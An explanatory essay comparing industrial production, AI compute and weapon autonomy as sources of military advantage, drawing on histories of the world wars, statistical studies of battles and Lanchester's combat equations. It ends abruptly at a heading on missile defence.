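# Industrial and Compute Depth versus Battlefield Autonomy as Sources of Military Advantage

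## What do industrial depth, compute depth and battlefield autonomy mean?

States fight wars with people, weapons and the economies that supply both, and military thinkers have long disagreed about which of these matters most for victory. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the disagreement. Armies now put AI software on drones to help find and hit targets, while companies and governments spend heavily on the chips and data centres that AI needs. One view is that advantage in future wars will go to the state with the most factories, energy and chips, because it can keep replacing what it loses. A rival view is that it will go to the state whose weapons need the least human steering. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people using the same words for a fight that lasts a day and a war that lasts years.

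### Attrition and industrial depth

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Nicholas Murray's *Attrition Warfare* (2016), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, adds that the wearing down can be moral as well as physical, since an army may lose the will to fight while it still has men and shells. Attrition is usually contrasted with manoeuvre, which means moving forces to a place where the enemy fights at a disadvantage. In practice, each helps the other. An army manoeuvres so that it will lose less than the enemy in the next fight, and it often has to wear down a defence before it has room to move. Amos Fox argues in *A Theory of Attrition* that terrain and the layout of the opposing forces often force an army into attrition, whatever it would prefer.

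Attrition capacity is how long and how fully a state can replace its losses, from stocks, factories, finance, manpower and allies. For example, an army that has 3,000 tanks and loses 150 a month would run out after 20 months without replacements. If its factories delivered 50 a month, the tanks would last 30 months; at 100 a month they would last 60, and at 150 they would never run out. Each additional 50 tanks a month adds more time than the previous 50. Cutting losses has the same effect as raising output. If the army built 50 tanks a month and cut its losses from 150 to 100, its tanks would also last 60 months. Real armies stop functioning well before they lose their last tank, and loss rates never hold steady. Still, a better weapon can add to endurance just as a new factory can, provided that it saves equipment or destroys the enemy's faster.

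People are harder to replace than tanks. In *The Attritional Art of War*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Alex Vershinin notes that a US Army platoon sergeant has at least seven years of service, which no three-month course can reproduce.

Industrial depth is a narrower idea, meaning the factories, materials, energy and labour that a state can turn to war production. Tyler Hacker (2025) writes in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* that a large gross domestic product is not enough to produce weapons, since a rich economy may consist largely of services and may depend on a rival for parts. Vershinin adds that efficient firms shed spare capacity in peacetime, and that a country which closes an industry may need decades to recover the skills. Some weapons require less industrial capacity than others. Planners call a weapon attritable if it is cheap enough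 to lose in quantity, and the standard example is a small drone made from parts also used in civilian goods.

### Compute depth, and training a model against running it

Compute depth is a state's stock and supply of AI chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Electricity is included because chips can't run without it and new grid connections are slow. The policy institute CEPA describes American connection queues that last years, and argues that if a country can't deliver gigawatts of power, its lead in AI will erode however many chips it has. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 percent of US output.

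How much computing a state needs depends on whether it is training AI models or running them. A model is a long list of numbers used to turn an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the word "tank". During training, a computer feeds the model many examples, measures how far each answer is from the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means calculating the answer for a new input with the numbers held fixed. Training can take an enormous amount of computing, but it happens before use, and engineers can then copy the finished model onto one drone or a hundred thousand. Running the model once takes far less computing, but the calculation must be repeated for every new input.

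Engineers usually train a weapon's AI model on computers behind the lines, then load it onto an edge chip, a small processor that runs the model on the weapon itself. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Ukrainian firms that train small models on small data sets so that the models can run on cheap onboard chips. One firm's kit, ZIR, fits a computer and a camera into a module about the size of a bar of soap. Engineers have to retrain the models on fresh footage as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

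A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, trained on very large amounts of computing power. It is too big to run on a small drone, so it runs in a data centre, and a headquarters needs a working connection to use it.

### The steps of autonomy

Battlefield autonomy is a weapon's ability to navigate, find targets, attack or coordinate without a human steering it. A weapon can have one of these abilities without the others.

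In remote piloting, a person does everything. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio until it hits the target. The radio link is the weak point because it can be blocked by hills or by electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio links, radar and satellite navigation. According to CSIS, Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut links within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control of the drone during the final approach.

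Terminal guidance covers that final approach. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the truck and marks the truck on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks it in the camera picture and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot is lost. A jammer therefore has little effect if the pilot locks on from outside its range. A person still finds the truck and chooses to destroy it. On the flight out, software can also estimate the drone's position where satellite navigation fails, by comparing successive camera images of the ground.

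With target recognition, software does part of the searching. As a drone passes over a wood, software trained on thousands of images marks a shape under the trees and labels it as artillery. The operator can accept or ignore the suggestion. If designers combine recognition with guidance and remove the operator's approval, the weapon finds and attacks targets on its own. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile for places where radio does not work. After a pilot launches it, the missile switches on its own sensor, searches for a matching aircraft and flies into it, and nobody can call it back.

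In a self-coordinating swarm, several weapons also share information and divide the work. An operator might assign six drones to a stretch of trench without steering any of them. Software on the drones determines which one scouts, which strikes first and which waits. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its task.

Analysts disagree about how far armies have progressed through these steps, especially in Ukraine, partly because manufacturers and journalists call any drone with one clever function "autonomous". The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, distinguishes such drones from autonomous ones. A drone that can home in on a type of target it has learned to recognise still needs people to direct it and to retrain its model when the surroundings change.

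Official definitions of autonomy depend on whether the weapon or its operator picks the target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, as most of today's precision-guided weapons do. Some weapons have met the definition of autonomous for decades. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, points to the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor can switch it to an automatic mode when missiles arrive faster than people can track them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive.

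Many people prefer the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to weapons that act alone while an operator supervises and can step in. Horowitz would drop both terms because they suggest constant supervision, which even an ordinary guided missile does not have after launch.

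Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, separate autonomy on the drone from orchestration, their term for software that merges reports from many sensors, tracks whose drone is where and assigns targets across a whole force. Their main example is Ukraine's Delta system. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include orchestration software that can pick targets and order strikes without an operator. The two kinds of software also need different amounts of compute, since a chip on the drone is enough for terminal guidance, but handling thousands of video feeds requires servers.

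### Winning an engagement, a campaign or a war

Claims about military advantage often don't specify whether the advantage helps win an engagement, a campaign or a war. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) reproduces the military historian Trevor Dupuy's definitions of these terms. An engagement is a fight between forces ranging from a company to a division (roughly a hundred to well over ten thousand soldiers) and normally lasts a day or two. A campaign is a series of operations towards one strategic goal, usually over several months. States fight wars for political or economic ends, and a war can last days but more often lasts months or years.

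Success at one level of war does not guarantee success at the next. A drone that hits its target eight times in ten, up from two for the older model, will win engagements. Whether it wins a campaign depends on how many such drones arrive each week and how soon the enemy finds a counter. The outcome of a war also depends on money, allies and the population's willingness to continue. Germany's spring offensives of 1918 took a great deal of ground, but Murray argues that the German losses contributed directly to the army's collapse that August.

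The confusion is easy to find in current writing. Bondar and Mande say of battlefield software that "whoever has the better glue wins more engagements, faster". Vershinin says that in a drawn-out conflict "the war is won by economies, not armies". Both could be right, since the first is about engagements and the second about wars. The two views conflict when Bondar and Mande compare the lead from such software with the lead that the first nuclear weapon gave. That comparison is a claim about whole wars, so it needs an argument that winning engagements faster ends a war before the loser's factories can make up for its losses.

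### Short wars and long wars

The length of the war also sharply separates the positions. Hacker distinguishes short wars, which both sides fight with what they already own, from long ones, in which they use that up and fight with what they can make. The practical boundary is the time it takes to expand production, since a factory that has not yet been built can't help in a war that ends before it opens. American planners before the Second World War expected expansion to take 18 months, but for many items it took two to three years.

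Defence budgets reflect a guess about how long the next war will last. The Wilson Center's *Short War, Long War, and Industrial Policy* describes two schools of thought. People who expect a short war want to spend on existing forces and leaps in technology, and they hope that visible strength now will deter a long war. People who expect a long war put more into production capacity. But one side cannot decide alone how long a war lasts. Vershinin criticises recent Taiwan war games for covering only a month, because a great power that loses the first month still has the people and industry to keep fighting.

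Computing power does not fit this scheme neatly. Unlike shells, chips in a data centre can be reused, so a state can use its whole stock every day of even a short war. Edge chips are more like shells because they are lost with the drones that carry them. Engineers can retrain a small model quickly, but building new data centres and supplying them with power takes far longer.

### The main positions

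Vershinin and Hacker are among those who think production matters most. They argue that wars between strong states tend to run long, and that the side that can keep replacing its losses wins a long war, even if the other side began with better weapons and better-trained troops.

Those who put autonomy first, including Bondar and Mande, reply that numbers are of little use without the means to direct them. They say a typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, so an army with better software can do more fighting with the same number of soldiers and act faster than its enemy.

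More recently, some writers have treated computing power as the industrial base of the coming period, much as steel was of an earlier one. In Fortune (2026), the retired US lieutenant general David Deptula argues that the nation with the best data infrastructure will have a decisive advantage in war. Phillips-Robins et al. argue more broadly that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power.

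Others doubt that equipment of any kind is decisive. They stress force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its people and equipment. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adopts the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall's view that technology only makes a military revolution possible, and that the revolution itself requires new ways of operating and often new organisations. For example, the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers, but the Americans gained the edge by working out better ways to organise and use them. Vershinin argues, however, that attrition also uses up skill, because casualties fall on trained soldiers and after enough of them the better army loses most of its advantage in skill.

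## Has the side that produced more usually won past wars?

Historians who argue that a better army loses its edge in a long war draw mostly on wars among great powers, above all the two world wars, which the side with the larger economies won. Political scientists have studied much larger sets of disputes, wars and battles, and found that the size of a state's economy and army predicts the winner poorly unless it is measured with some care.

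### Nolan's argument about attrition

Cathal Nolan, a military historian at Boston University, argued at length in *The Allure of Battle* (2017), and again in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), that brilliant generals win battles and sometimes campaigns, but states win major wars by outlasting the enemy. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, and Germany won almost every campaign it fought from 1939 to 1941, but all three eventually lost their wars.

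In the pattern Nolan describes, a state that expects a short war attacks, wins the opening battles and frightens other states into a coalition. The defender loses badly but keeps an army in the field, calls up men and money it had not yet used, and refuses to settle. From then on both sides lose people and equipment at rates neither had planned for, and the attacker usually runs short first. In Boston University's article about the book, *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan explains why governments don't stop at that point. Modern wars involve whole societies, and after the first few weeks a country may be fighting partly to justify the deaths it has already suffered. Nolan treats even Stalingrad as a battle that sped up Germany's losses, not as the turning point of the war.

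The claim covers a limited set of wars. Frank Hoffman, who reviewed Nolan's book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes its subject as wars between great powers from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. Nearly all the cases are European and on land, apart from a chapter on Japan. Nolan also accepts that endurance does not always win. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in a single summer, with one major battle at Königgrätz. In 1870 Prussian armies trapped the main French forces at Metz and Sedan within weeks, but Paris held out under siege until late January 1871, and irregular fighters harassed the Prussians for months.

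Nolan's "strategic depth" also covers more than production. Two of the examples are Russia's survival against Sweden in 1709 and against Napoleon in 1812, when distance, winter and manpower probably mattered more than workshops. Factories became the main source of endurance only later, once armies were using up shells, vehicles and aircraft faster than any peacetime stock could cover.

### The Second World War

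The Second World War is one test of whether production decides long wars. In *World War II* (2015), Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, compares the economies of the five main powers in 1944. Harrison puts the British, German and Soviet economies at about the same size, Japan's well below them, and the American economy at the size of the other four combined.

If the wartime economies of Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each count as 1 and Japan's as one half, the American economy counts as 3.5. The three Allies then outweigh Germany and Japan by 5.5 to 1.5, or nearly four to one. Some historians rate Japan's economy about level with the Soviet Union's, which would lower the ratio to nearly three to one. Without the United States, the first ratio falls to 2 to 1.5. All five countries had fully mobilised by 1944, and the size of each economy limited what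 it could make, so the Allied lead in munitions was probably similar.

In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien shows that most of the powers devoted the larger part of this output to aircraft, warships and the weapons these carried. Harrison compares the shares for 1943 and 1944 and adds a Soviet figure. Air and naval weapons took 83 percent of Japan's arms output, 74 percent of America's, and 65 percent of both Germany's and Britain's. They took only 33 percent of the Soviet Union's, and the rest went to its ground forces. (The British figure counts workers and the others count value, so the comparison is rough.) O'Brien concludes that the centre of the war lay in the air and at sea. The Eastern Front, where the largest armies fought, used up a fairly small part of what Germany made.

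Famous land battles also destroyed less equipment than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024), an anonymous reader's review of O'Brien, gives figures for Kursk in July 1943, the largest tank battle of the war. Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten heaviest days. Its factories built more than 12,000 that year, or about 33 a day, enough to replace the loss in about eleven days. Many of the destroyed vehicles were old models, and their replacements were better.

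O'Brien argues that the Axis lost far more equipment before it reached battle than in battle. Factories never built some of it because bombs had damaged them or submarines had sunk ships carrying their materials. The Allies lost equipment this way too. In 1942 and 1943, German submarines sank raw materials that the United States would probably have used to build at least twice as many aircraft as German pilots destroyed in combat.

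Other equipment broke down or disappeared on the way to the front. After the war, American analysts estimated that Germany lost 15,327 aircraft at the front in 1944 and about 15,000 outside combat. Bombing explains much of the loss outside combat. Germany moved aircraft production into underground factories far from their suppliers, quality fell, and aircraft broke down on delivery flights. Germany lost about half of its 1,400 Me 262 jet fighters outside combat. Attacks on fuel plants also left too little petrol to train pilots properly.

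Japan had the same problem, but worse. Early in the war, carriers delivered aircraft to the forward bases. After the American navy drove the carriers away, pilots with little navigation training had to fly from island to island, and in the worst cases up to half of the aircraft never arrived.

This complicates the claim that production won the war. The Allied lead in working weapons grew partly because the Allies were already winning in the air and at sea. Their factories built the bombers and submarines that then shut down enemy factories. Comparing output in 1944 therefore overstates the role of production, because fighting had created part of the gap. Some output was also wasted. Germany's V-2 rocket killed several thousand civilians but had almost no military effect. By O'Brien's estimate, Germany spent as much on it as on all the armoured vehicles it built from 1939 to 1945.

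Harrison, who once argued that the Eastern Front was decisive, accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien pushes it too far. Germany's factories could replace the 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns it lost at Stalingrad, but not the 800,000 men. Aircraft, ships and factories all need territory to operate from. The Allies did not finally disarm Germany until their infantry had occupied it. If the Soviet Union had lost in the east, the war in the Atlantic and Pacific would have been much harder and longer.

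Harrison concludes that no single theatre decided the war. Each government had to divide its effort among ships, aircraft and infantry. If another million spent on aircraft would have helped more than the same million spent on tanks, a sensible government would have moved money to aircraft until the difference disappeared. An extra million would then have helped equally wherever it was spent, so nobody could single out one weapon or front as decisive.

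However, equal returns on the last million spent on each front do not mean that each front contributed equally in total. Governments also did not always spend sensibly, as Germany's V-2 program shows.

Harrison also writes that in both world wars Germany had the better combat organisation and its armies could inflict heavier casualties than they suffered, and that only the Allies' growing lead in armament, especially in ships and aircraft, offset this. Few cases come closer to a direct test of fighting quality against production, and the side that could produce more won both times. But these are only two wars, both lost by the same country, whose own diplomacy had helped to assemble the coalition against it each time.

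In *War and Power* (2025), O'Brien treats economic and technological strength as one of five sources of power, along with leadership, society, the way a state builds its armed forces, and allies.

### Larger samples of disputes, wars and battles

Historians choose which wars to study, and the world wars are an obvious choice. Political scientists who want to know whether resources predict victory in general usually start from the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a state's military spending, number of soldiers, energy use, iron and steel output, urban population and total population. The capability ratio is one side's score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. If one state scores 0.06 and its opponent 0.02, the stronger state's ratio is 0.75.

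Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts who comes out ahead in militarised disputes (confrontations where a state threatens or uses force) barely better than random guessing. They then trained machine-learning models to combine the same underlying data, and the resulting score was about ten times better at predicting outcomes. The raw numbers on soldiers, steel and population therefore do contain information about who will prevail, but the usual formula discards most of that information.

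This is weaker evidence against production than it sounds, because most militarised disputes never become wars, and a border incident that lasts a week ends before factory output can affect it. The index is also dated. Steinback and Childs (2023) note in *The Deficiency of Disparity* that a state scores higher for using more energy, even if, like the Soviet Union, it used more energy to produce less.

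The record is somewhat better for wars alone. Ivan Arreguín-Toft compared military strength and population in 196 wars over two centuries and found that the stronger side won 71 percent. But when the weaker side avoided a conventional fight, usually by turning to guerrilla warfare, it won almost 64 percent of the time.

Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that part of the problem is counting gross resources. A poor, populous country can have a large economy and still have little to spare for war, since most of its output goes on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. If two countries each produce 1,000 units and each person needs 1.5 units to live, a country of 100 people has 850 units left over, while a country of 500 has 250. Beckley deducts these kinds of costs, and the net figure predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years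 more accurately than gross figures do. In 1850, for example, Britain ruled India even though its economy was only half the size of India's, but its income per head was four times as high.

Income per head is also correlated with how well armies fight. The political scientists Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long cleaned up a data set of 381 battles fought since 1900. They measured fighting quality by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a low ratio is good for the attacker. In their analysis, education, culture, democracy and relations between a government and its officers all seemed to make a difference.

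When the same regression includes each side's income per head, attackers that are richer relative to the defender inflict more casualties for each one they suffer. Education and most of the cultural differences then no longer matter, and democracy is associated with worse performance. The income result holds after dropping the most lopsided pairings, and after keeping only one battle a month for each pair of enemies, so that a single long campaign doesn't count dozens of times.

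The result is weaker for heavy industry itself. If steel output or energy use per head replaces income as the measure, the effect disappears once the analysis includes cultural differences. The effect of military spending per soldier also disappears in the full analysis, which suggests that spending more isn't enough to make an army better. The standard example is Italy, which spent more on defence in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States did. But it had less than 3 percent of the world's manufacturing, and it entered the war with biplanes and 3.5-ton tanks. Richer economies make more reliable equipment and have the mechanics and managers to keep it running.

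In *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars*, Max Plithides (2025) studied states that have money but little industry. Plithides analysed more than 200 battles fought between 1970 and 2020 and found that states heavily dependent on oil and gas income suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they were richer and spent more on each soldier. At least one side was such a state in 48 percent of battles since 1969. The explanation is that energy exports push up wages and the exchange rate until local manufacturers can't compete, and the country then lacks the technicians an army needs. In the 1990s, for instance, Saudi Arabia bought 315 Abrams tanks and put 200 of them in storage because it lacked trained crews.

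Plithides estimates that weak manufacturing accounts for at least 70 percent of the link between energy dependence and poor results in battle. I would not rely heavily on the exact number, because many oil states also keep their officers weak for fear of coups, and the two influences are difficult to separate. Plithides also answers the objection that Western countries have lost factories too, arguing that software, engineering and logistics jobs replaced much of the factory work there and that armies can recruit from those fields as well.

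Casualties per soldier measure how well an army fights but are weak evidence of whether it can replace its losses, so none of this work on battles shows that the bigger producer wins wars. But an army's quality seems to depend partly on the economy behind it, which makes it harder to treat industry and quality as rival explanations.

### Biddle's theory of force employment

Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, gives a different explanation for why some armies beat others, based on how they fight. Since about 1900, weapons have been deadly enough to kill troops who cross open ground in a mass, and later inventions have mainly increased the distance at which this happens. Armies therefore have to stay hidden while still moving, and Biddle calls the methods they had worked out by 1918 the modern system. Soldiers spread out in small groups that can act on their own. One group fires to keep the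 defenders' heads down while another runs to the next piece of cover, and infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. On a larger scale, defenders hold positions in depth with reserves behind them, while attackers concentrate at a few points and stay thin elsewhere.

An army that has mastered what Biddle calls the modern system is hard to hit even with very good weapons. When two such armies meet, new technology therefore changes the outcome surprisingly little. An army that hasn't mastered it becomes more vulnerable with each improvement in the enemy's weapons, so the gap between competent and incompetent armies has grown. A large force is an advantage only if enough of it survives to fight, which is why Biddle considers economic and industrial strength a poor indicator of military power. Many states never master the system because it is complicated and creates political and social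 problems.

To test his theory, Biddle looked for operations in which theories based on technology or numbers make a clear prediction. Conditions for Operation Michael, the first of Germany's spring offensives of 1918, should have been nearly ideal for the defenders, yet the attack succeeded by Biddle's measure, which was taking ground. Conditions for Operation Goodwood, an Allied attempt to break out of Normandy in July 1944, should have been nearly ideal for the attackers, yet it failed. Biddle also ran statistical tests on three databases and refought a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in Janus, a Pentagon simulator, varying technology and tactics in seven ways while holding the rest of the battle constant. The results favoured his theory each time.

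Michael and Goodwood also show the limits of Biddle's theory, since Germany came out ahead in both operations but lost both wars. The theory seeks to explain only operations, meaning linked battles that follow from one plan, and only those fought over territory on land. It excludes war at sea, guerrilla war and bombing meant to terrorise civilians, so Biddle did not test much of what O'Brien considers decisive. Biddle also claims more broadly that force employment has mattered more than technology or numerical superiority in twentieth-century warfare. The case for this is strong for land campaigns but much weaker for whole wars.

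The approach has also been of little use for forecasting so far. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) reports Biddle's own admission that predictions based on force employment have a "poor" record. Predictions based on equipment are no better. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the closest estimate of American casualties was more than double the actual number, and most were more than ten times too high. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion.

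### Where the larger producer lost, or production came too late

Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940. Allied leaders and most German planners had expected a long war of attrition like the previous one. France lost before it could turn its economy fully to arms production, and after surrendering it could neither build weapons nor organise its men. Production theories do little to explain how a skilful campaign defeated a major industrial country.

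The campaign did not decide the war, though, because Britain went on fighting and Germany later attacked the Soviet Union. Whether 1940 counts as a counterexample depends on whether the question is about France or the coalition. A state with no ally still fighting would probably find the answer for France more relevant.

Some wars end before factories can increase production. The war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 lasted less than two weeks, and the conventional part of the 2003 war in Iraq lasted little more than a month. The larger state won both with weapons it already owned. Steinback and Childs regard such short, limited wars as the norm and long wars between states as the exception. Their view is compatible with Nolan's, which concerns wars between great powers, but it means that Nolan's pattern covers a small share of all wars.

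The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 fits the production view less well. Russia scored 0.11 on the index of national capability, more than double Japan's score, but lost. Steinback and Childs attribute this to Japan's better forces and its greater ability to bring them to the theatre. Russia had to supply an army in Manchuria over a railway thousands of kilometres long, so most of its strength stayed far from the fighting. The war also ended in a negotiated peace after a year and a half, long before Russia had used up its men or its money.

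In Vietnam the United States far outproduced its enemy and still lost. Biddle cites the North Vietnamese army of 1965–72 as poorly equipped but well handled, the kind of force that analysts underrate when they count weapons. Skill was only one reason North Vietnam won. It got most of its heavy weapons from the Soviet Union and China, so American bombers could not reach the factories that supplied it. Washington also limited its aims. It never invaded the North, partly because it feared that China would intervene as it had in Korea. Hanoi was fighting to unify its own country and accepted losses that no American government would have accepted for South Vietnam.

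The Taliban similarly survived for twenty years in Afghanistan, partly because other American concerns ruled out destroying them in Pakistan. In wars like these, total output matters less than the share each government is willing to commit, and for how long.

### Which confrontations become wars

States don't fight at random, which distorts any count of who wins wars. Suppose a strong state makes demands on a hundred weaker ones. Eighty give way because they expect to lose. The other twenty fight because they have advantages that economic figures don't measure, such as mountains, a well-trained army, a powerful ally or a cause their people will die for. If the weaker states win ten of those wars, the strong state has still got its way in ninety of the hundred disputes, but a researcher who counts only wars will find that strength makes no difference.

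Biddle used the simulator partly because of this problem, since an experimenter can set up battles that real governments would have avoided. Carroll and Kenkel's data help a little because they include confrontations that stopped short of war, but they still omit cases where a state gave in before anybody threatened force. Studies of actual wars therefore probably understate the value of production, since some of that value comes from leading opponents to avoid war.

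The history of long wars has a bias in the other direction, because anyone who studies only those wars will tend to find that endurance decided them. A war won in a summer, as Prussia's was in 1866, never becomes a war of attrition and tends to drop out of the discussion. Nolan discusses the quick Prussian victories, which makes the bias smaller than in some popular versions of the argument but doesn't remove it. It would be more useful to know how often a quick victory was realistic at the start of a war, but nobody has a good count of that.

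### When production has decided wars

Greater production has decided wars when the state that had it also had time to use it. The Channel and the strongest navy in Europe protected Britain, and two oceans protected the United States. The Soviet Union could lose an enormous amount of territory in 1941 and still move its munitions factories to places the German army never reached. France had no such protection in 1940. A state that planned to win by outproducing its enemy had to survive the two to three years that expanding production often took, protected by its own defences or an ally's.

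Output also has to reach the front. In 1943 Japan made as much steel as the Soviet Union, and its navy doubled its number of aircraft between 1943 and 1944. By then American submarines and carrier aircraft were sinking the freighters and tankers that brought oil and ore from its conquests. Japan had plenty of factories, but it lost control of the sea routes that supplied them. By 1945 the government had set up more than 34,000 small stills to turn pine needles into aviation fuel.

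In both world wars, the coalition's combined output mattered more than any one member's. Britain paid for and supplied much of the French, Russian and Italian war effort in the First World War, and the Soviet Union received massive aid in the Second. O'Brien estimates that the United States used only about half of its own resources to wear Japan down, leaving the rest for Europe. A state with a middling economy and rich, committed allies has therefore often been better placed than a larger state that fought alone, but only for as long as those allies stayed in the war.

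The larger producer can win without fighting better than its enemy. In both world wars, German armies did more damage relative to their losses than their enemies did, but Germany still lost. There must be some limit to this, because Iraq's large, well-equipped army collapsed in a ground war of about 100 hours in 1991, a collapse that Biddle blames on how Iraq used it. Nobody has established where that limit is, and it has probably moved as weapons have improved. An army that can't protect itself from modern firepower may lose its equipment faster than any economy could replace it.

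Lastly, the government has to care enough about the outcome to keep spending. In the world wars the main powers believed their survival or their empires were at stake, and they put a large part of their economies into the fight. Most wars since 1945 have meant much less to the richer side. American factories could have supplied the war in Vietnam for many more years, but voters and Congress were no longer willing to continue it.

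## How many cheap weapons does it take to beat a better one?

The world wars suggest that a larger producer can beat a better army if the gap in quality isn't too wide. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for calculating how large a gap numbers can overcome, using only how many weapons each side has and how fast each weapon destroys the enemy's. Analysts still use the equations to compare a few expensive aircraft with many cheap drones. The result depends heavily on whether all the larger side's weapons can fight at the same time.

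### The square law and the linear law

Suppose Red has R aircraft, each of which destroys r enemy aircraft an hour, and Blue has B aircraft, each of which destroys b an hour. Every aircraft can see and shoot at the enemy, which analysts call aimed fire. Red's losses then depend on how many Blue aircraft are shooting, and Blue's losses on how many Red ones are:

dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

Here dR/dt is the rate at which Red's numbers change. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, works out the winner without solving for time. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dB = bB/rR, which rearranges to rR dR = bB dB. Adding up both sides over the whole battle (integrating) shows that one quantity stays the same from start to finish:

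rR² − bB² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so Red can never reach zero. Red's fighting strength is therefore rR² and Blue's is bB². Under this square law, doubling the quality of a force doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because a force twice as large fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

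In hand-to-hand fighting, extra numbers help much less. If two groups of spearmen meet in a narrow pass, only the front ranks can fight. Each side loses people at a steady rate, however many it has in reserve, so the ratio of losses never changes. The quantity rR − bB now stays constant, and fighting strength grows only in proportion to numbers, which is called the linear law.

The linear law also covers shells fired blindly into an area. A larger force fires more shells but also has more people where the enemy's shells land, and the two effects cancel out. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) therefore applies the linear law to both ancient battles and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. MacKay adds that blind fire becomes less effective as the enemy spreads out. Troops who hide well can force their opponent from a square-law fight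 into a linear one.

People often misuse the square law by counting one better weapon as several weaker ones. In MacKay's example, 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks count as 1,600 units because each tank is treated as 30 soldiers. Squaring that total wrongly squares the tanks' quality as well as their number. Similarly, 300 aircraft that are nine times better than the enemy's do not count as 2,700 aircraft.

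### RAND's example of 950 aircraft against 300

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI favours quantity over quality. In its main example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, one air force has 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other has 950 cheaper ones. The better aircraft are nine times as lethal.

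Under the square law, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The larger has 950², or 902,500, so it wins. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, which is the number of cheap aircraft that survive after destroying all 300 of the better ones.

The winner loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300, a little over two for each one it destroys. A ninefold advantage produces nine kills per loss only when the two sides are equal in number. When 300 aircraft face 950, the smaller side starts with fewer than three kills per loss, and the ratio falls from there.

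The factor of nine comes from the Second World War. RAND analysts estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in combat, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Since three squared is nine, three times as many Mustangs would cancel the jet's advantage. The analysts think nine is probably close to the largest advantage a country can get over a capable opponent. That judgement rests largely on one aircraft, which was never fairly tested because Germany lost so many of them outside combat. Still, a capable opponent usually copies or counters a better weapon before the gap grows much wider.

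The linear law reverses the result. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950. It destroys all the cheap aircraft and loses about 106 of its own, one for every nine it shoots down. The cheap side would need more than 2,700 aircraft to win.

### What the same money buys

RAND's report uses "precise mass", a term coined by Michael Horowitz, for large numbers of cheap weapons, such as one-way attack drones, with accuracy that once required expensive missiles. It uses "affordable mass" for the cost of fielding weapons in large numbers. RAND estimates that the J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone.

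A country could therefore buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one J-20. Under the square law, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times better (4.7²) to break even, far above RAND's supposed limit of nine. Under the linear law, it would only have to be 4.7 times better, which is well within that limit. At these prices, 950 robotic fighters cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so the larger force in RAND's example could also be the cheaper one. In earlier wars, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total.

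This result depends heavily on the price ratio, which nobody knows well. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* quotes an estimate by Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, of $25–30 million for one of the service's planned autonomous combat aircraft. That was roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed one. Under the square law, a crewed aircraft at ten times the price would have to be 100 times better to break even. But ScienceBlog puts the price of an F-35, America's main stealth fighter, at about $80 million, only about three times Kendall's figure. The F-35 would then need to be only seven to ten times better.

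Comparing purchase prices also leaves out missiles, fuel and ground crews. A cheap aircraft that fires an expensive missile is not cheap to use.

### How a missile defence fails

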